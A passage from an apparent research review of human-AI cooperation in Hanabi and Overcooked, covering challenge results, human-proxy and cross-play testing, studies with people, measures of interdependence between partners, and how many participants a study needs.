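| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
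| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |

With two players, off-belief learning beat every method that had 1,000 human games. But with the full dataset, about a hundred times larger, the best response to a clone scored 1.55 points higher than off-belief learning. If its score rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, it would overtake off-belief learning at around 10,000 games. This is only a rough guess, because two data points can't establish how the score grows with data. The best response's score of 22.59 also makes it look better than it is, because the clone and the proxies learned from the same games.

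The clone trained on a thousand games played badly, losing all its lives in at least half of its games with the proxies, yet training with it produced the second-best two-player agent. Yang and colleagues had found that training with a bad enough clone is worse than self-play, but this agent scored nearly twice as high as the self-play agent. A cooperator can evidently learn how people use hints by training with a clone that can't finish a game by itself.

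In two-player games, the same clone was less useful as an anchor than as a partner, with HDR-IPPO scoring 12.76. In three-player games, clones were more useful as anchors. Dizdarević and colleagues don't explain this, but the three-player clones were much weaker, and a cooperator can learn little from partners who lose almost every game. The researchers had no off-belief learning agent trained for three players, so the evidence that off-belief learning outperforms methods using small human datasets comes only from the two-player game.

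FCP did poorly in both versions, even with 144 partners from 36 training runs. Strouse and colleagues had warned that more complex games might need unrealistically large populations, and Hanabi appears to be such a game. But Dizdarević and colleagues were able to train the final cooperator only once, so the poor result may be partly due to chance.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played Hanabi without any training on the game. Giving it a description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score but made almost no difference with three players. It played only 100 games in each condition, so its small lead in the three-player table could easily be due to chance. Newer models may do much better.

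In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict human moves in unseen games. In the two-player version, the clone had the lowest cross-entropy of the entrants, 0.86, or a typical probability of 0.42 for the person's actual move. Off-belief learning, trained without human games, scored 1.33, or a probability of 0.26. The best response to the clone scored 10.82, or about 0.00002. It was among the best teammates despite being one of the worst predictors, while the clone was the worst teammate. A cooperator needs to respond well to people, which doesn't require it to play as they would.

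All of these scores come from games with models. The proxies represent skilled players from one website who follow one family of conventions, and self-play has removed most of the players' blunders from the proxies. Off-belief learning at level 4 averaged 21.04 with these proxies but only 16.76 with the plain clone of BoardGameArena players. That difference is larger than the gap between the two leading entries with little or no human data. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies must ultimately be validated in games with people, which they leave to future work.

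## How generalisation to real people is tested

Researchers commonly test whether a cooperator can work with strangers by pairing it with agents it did not train with (cross-play), with a human proxy, or with people. The Hanabi challenge uses one of these tests, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses all three. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), trains partners that lose points for getting close to a chosen state of the game, so they have to find another way to complete the task. The cooperator trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without human data.

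### What each test can show

To measure cross-play, Kang and colleagues trained each method from ten random seeds and averaged V(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs of different runs i and j. In one task, four agents start in the middle of a small grid with four goals and score most when each stands on a different goal, which they can do in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other runs, while SBC agents scored 982 with copies and 957 with agents from other runs.

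SBC agents therefore depend very little on the accidents of one training run, but their habits may still not suit people. If every run of a method taught cars to drive on the left, the cars would get a perfect cross-play score but would crash in France, where people drive on the right. Kang and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test with partners from other training methods, but those partners too had learned by practising for the game's reward.

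A small gap between self-play and cross-play doesn't show that agents coordinate well, either. In Forced Coordination, MEP agents scored 38 with copies of themselves and 43 with agents from other training runs, a gap of only 5 points. SBC's gap was 33 points, but its agents scored 160 with those from other runs.

A proxy test exposes a cooperator to the human habits that the clone has captured, and a computer can run thousands of games cheaply. These games can reveal, for example, that the cooperator gets stuck when its partner stands still. But a frozen clone doesn't learn from one game to the next, lose patience or take over all the cooking in response to the cooperator. Only games with people test a cooperator against such reactions. Those games are expensive, and researchers can't repeat them exactly, because someone who has played once is no longer a beginner.

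### When one clone grades another

A proxy test is circular if the cooperator's training partner and the proxy are clones trained on the same human data. Carroll and colleagues split the recorded games between the two clones. This detects a cooperator that exploits quirks of particular games, but not one that exploits a mistake both clones make.

The training clone and the proxy can both overstate how well a cooperator will score with people. Training favours cooperators whose scores the training clone overstates by a large amount. Testing with the proxy would reveal this if the two clones' errors were unrelated. But the clones usually have the same design and learn from the same group of players, so the proxy is likely to overstate the same cooperators' scores.

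In the earlier Hanabi example, the strange hint never appears in the data, so a second clone may well react to it as the first did. The hint would then count as a success in the test, even though it confuses people.

A proxy can also be based on too little data. Zhang and colleagues built their test proxies from five long games per kitchen, and from only three for Forced Coordination. The test was not circular, because their cooperators had not trained with human data, but a few games can't cover the range of human play.

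Liang and colleagues did not use the proxy to assess agents trained with a clone, because such agents can easily exploit a proxy. Even the Hanabi challenge's secret proxies may share faults with an entrant's own clone. A proxy with a different design, built from different players' games, would be a better check.

### The studies with people

The table lists the main studies with people. One of them, *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the two players relied on each other. "New" means not seen by the study's main agent in training.

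| Study | People | Task | Length of play | New | Human data in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | Overcooked, five kitchens | five games each | people | yes |
| Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020 | 20 | Hanabi | whole games | people | no |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | Overcooked | 20 one-minute games each | people | no |
| Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022 | 56 | Hanabi | one game per agent | people | yes |
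| Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022 | 62 | Diplomacy | 200 games in total | people | yes |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | 80 | Overcooked, two kitchens | one-minute games with nine agents | people | yes |
| Jha and colleagues, 2025 | 80 | Overcooked, two kitchens | – | people and kitchens | no |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2025 | 31 | Overcooked, two kitchens | timed games | people | no |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 201 | Writing with an assistant | at least eight turns | people and topics | prompted language model |
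| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 40 | Overcooked, five kitchens | 35 one-minute games each | people | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 73 | Overcooked, two kitchens | six games of 200 steps each | people and kitchens | no |
| Suh and colleagues, 2026 | 283 | Writing with an assistant | at least five turns | people and topics | yes |

None of the game studies in the table tests a learned human prior on a new task with live people. The agents that learned from human data played in familiar games or kitchens, and the two methods tested in new kitchens used no human data. Yang and colleagues tested a partner model in new kitchens, but with a simulated player instead of people. Suh and colleagues came closest to combining all three elements, because their best simulator learned from real users and participants chose their own writing tasks. But requests for writing help were probably common in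 the simulator's training data.

The participants are also a narrow group. Many came from websites that pay people to take part in studies, and Biswas and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 31. Liang and colleagues hope that work like theirs will lead to robots that help elderly or disabled people, but only 6% of their participants were 49 or older. Zhang and colleagues' participants had a wider age range, from 19 to 72, with a median of 28.5.

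### What a team score hides

A team can score well because the person makes up for a poor partner. Suppose someone working alone delivers three soups a minute. The team still delivers three if the agent stands idle, or if the agent delivers one but gets in the way so much that the person delivers only two. Comparing the team's score with what the person scores working alone would show that neither agent adds anything.

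Sometimes the agent does the work and leaves the person little to do. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study complained that PPO-BC "did everything by himself" and didn't see the onions the participant had put on the counter. Questionnaires can show differences that aren't reflected in the score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the cooperator trained with a GAMMA model of human games scored slightly lower than PPO-BC, but participants rated it more favourably.

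Agents could also rank differently depending on how fast they are allowed to act. An agent can choose an action at every time step, but a person can't when there are several steps a second. At full speed, an agent may score well by doing most of the work alone. If the experimenter slows it to human speed, the score depends more on how well the agent and the person divide the work.

Short games leave an agent little time to benefit from adapting to its partner. Suppose one agent scores 1.5 points a second throughout. Another scores 0.75 points a second for the first 20 seconds, while it works out what its partner is doing, and 1.8 after that. The first agent leads 90 to 87 after one minute, but the second leads 303 to 270 after three.

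### How much each partner depends on the other

To examine how a team earned its score, Biswas and colleagues rewrite each recorded game as a series of actions with preconditions and effects. For example, putting an onion on a counter has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition for picking it up there. When an effect of one player's action meets a precondition of the other player's later action, they count the pair as an *interdependence*.

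An interdependence is *constructive* if it contributes to the goal and isn't circular. When one player passes another an onion, the onion must end up in a soup the team wanted to make. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before, so passing an onion back and forth doesn't count.

They tested FCP, MEP and two other population methods, HSP and COLE. The table shows the results with people in Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter is efficient but optional. An "offer" is an action by the person that the agent could build on, such as leaving an onion on the counter. The third column of figures gives the number of constructive interdependencies per soup, with each soup worth 20 points.

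| Agent | Team score | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 70% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 82% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.67 | 81% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 98% |

A soup takes three onions, so a team that passed every onion would have at least three constructive interdependencies per soup. All four teams were far below that. Team score and constructive interdependence were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19). The teams with FCP had the most interdependence per soup and the lowest score, so more interdependence doesn't by itself make a better team. Two cooks who make separate soups and stay out of each other's way may do well.

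People also put an onion down to free their hands, so some of the ignored offers may not have been offers. A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem because the partner always put onions on the counter for the agent to collect. COLE ignored 89% of these offers, MEP ignored 76%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them. Teams with HSP or FCP scored nothing.

In Forced Coordination, the correlation with the score was much higher (r = 0.81), largely because the layout requires players to work together. Each soup needs three onions and a dish passed across the divide, which makes four constructive interdependencies. Teams of people and COLE averaged 56.87 points, or 2.84 soups, and 11.37 interdependencies, almost exactly four per soup. The measure adds information only where players can choose whether to work together.

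Biswas and colleagues also added 0.3 points to the training reward for each constructive interdependence. Over 5 million steps, agents trained with FCP, MEP and HSP learned to produce more of these interdependences, with little change in the task score. These training results don't show whether people would find the agents easier to work with.

### Whether simulated rankings match rankings with people

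The same study reports each agent's scores when playing with a copy of itself, with a human proxy and with people. Playing with a copy is self-play, not cross-play, but still a useful comparison.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: copy / proxy / people | Forced Coordination: copy / proxy / people |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 / 100 / 76 | 200 / 200 / 57 |
| MEP | 100 / 140 / 50 | 140 / 180 / 44 |
| HSP | 120 / 160 / 41 | 100 / 180 / 61 |
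| FCP | 60 / 100 / 23 | 80 / 120 / 35 |

In Counter Circuit, the proxy ranked HSP first, MEP second and COLE joint last with FCP, while people scored highest with COLE, then MEP, then HSP. The four agents form six pairs in each kitchen. Leaving out ties, the proxy ranked the better agent higher in 6 of 10 pairs, where chance would give about 5. Most of those 6 pairs included FCP, the weakest agent, and among the other three agents the proxy was right in only 1 of 5 pairs. Self-play was right in 8 of 11 pairs overall. With 31 people, some of the differences in human scores are probably due to chance, but these results give no sign that the proxy predicted human scores better than self-play did.

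Kang and colleagues' three sets of results agree on little beyond which agent is best. SBC ranked first with the proxy and with people in all five kitchens, and in cross-play in four. The table compares average cross-play scores, with and without the kitchen where scores varied most, to the number of deliveries per game with people.

| Agent | Cross-play, five kitchens | Without Asymmetric Advantages | Deliveries with people |
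|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 279 | 225 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 160 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 68 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 132 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 102 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 119 | 2.1 |

E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores over the five kitchens but came second and third in deliveries with people. However, the delivery counts seem to include only the agent's deliveries, not the whole team's. SBC agents received 2.2 items per game and passed 1.4. If these counts covered both players, items received could not exceed items passed. FCP may rank low partly because it left deliveries to the person.

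Zhang and colleagues' CECP also came first in all three kinds of test. Such agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because each winner was the researchers' own new method, and they might never have published a method that did well in simulation but failed with people. Kang and colleagues also tuned SBC separately for each kitchen, which could have helped it in every test. In Hanabi, other-play beat ordinary self-play both in cross-play and with people, but the difference between the two methods was large, which made them easy to rank.

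Rankings from games with people can change when the test is repeated. Liang and colleagues tested six of their methods in both an early and a later round of human games, using the same two kitchens. The two rounds agreed on the order of 28 of the 30 pairs of methods. The scores were much less stable. In Counter Circuit, the score of the cooperator trained with a GAMMA model of the FCP population fell from 78 to 58, perhaps because the agents or the recruits had changed. Comparing agents within one study is therefore much safer than comparing scores from different studies.

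### How many people a small difference needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points, about the size of the gap between MEP and its GAMMA version in Counter Circuit. If different people play with each agent, the number needed per agent is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

where δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation of scores between games. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

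Liang and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.96 points for these two agents. If each of their 80 participants played one game with each agent, σ is about 1.96 × √80, or 17.5. The study would then need n = 2 × 7.84 × 17.5²/5² ≈ 192 people per agent, or 384 in total. The published standard errors may be too small, so σ could plausibly be 25, in which case the study would need 392 people per agent.

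Having everyone play with both agents removes some of the variation between people. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 96 people are enough. With 40 people, as in Kang and colleagues' study, the same design can reliably detect differences of about 8 points or more. Nine agents make 36 pairs, and a strict correction for that many comparisons raises the number of people needed from about 96 to about 200.

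These figures include only the variation between games. Liang et al. and Kang et al. used five trained copies of each agent, and some copies may play better than others. If the copies' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 10 × √(2/5), or 6.3 points, even with unlimited participants. Detecting a 5-point difference would therefore also require training more copies.
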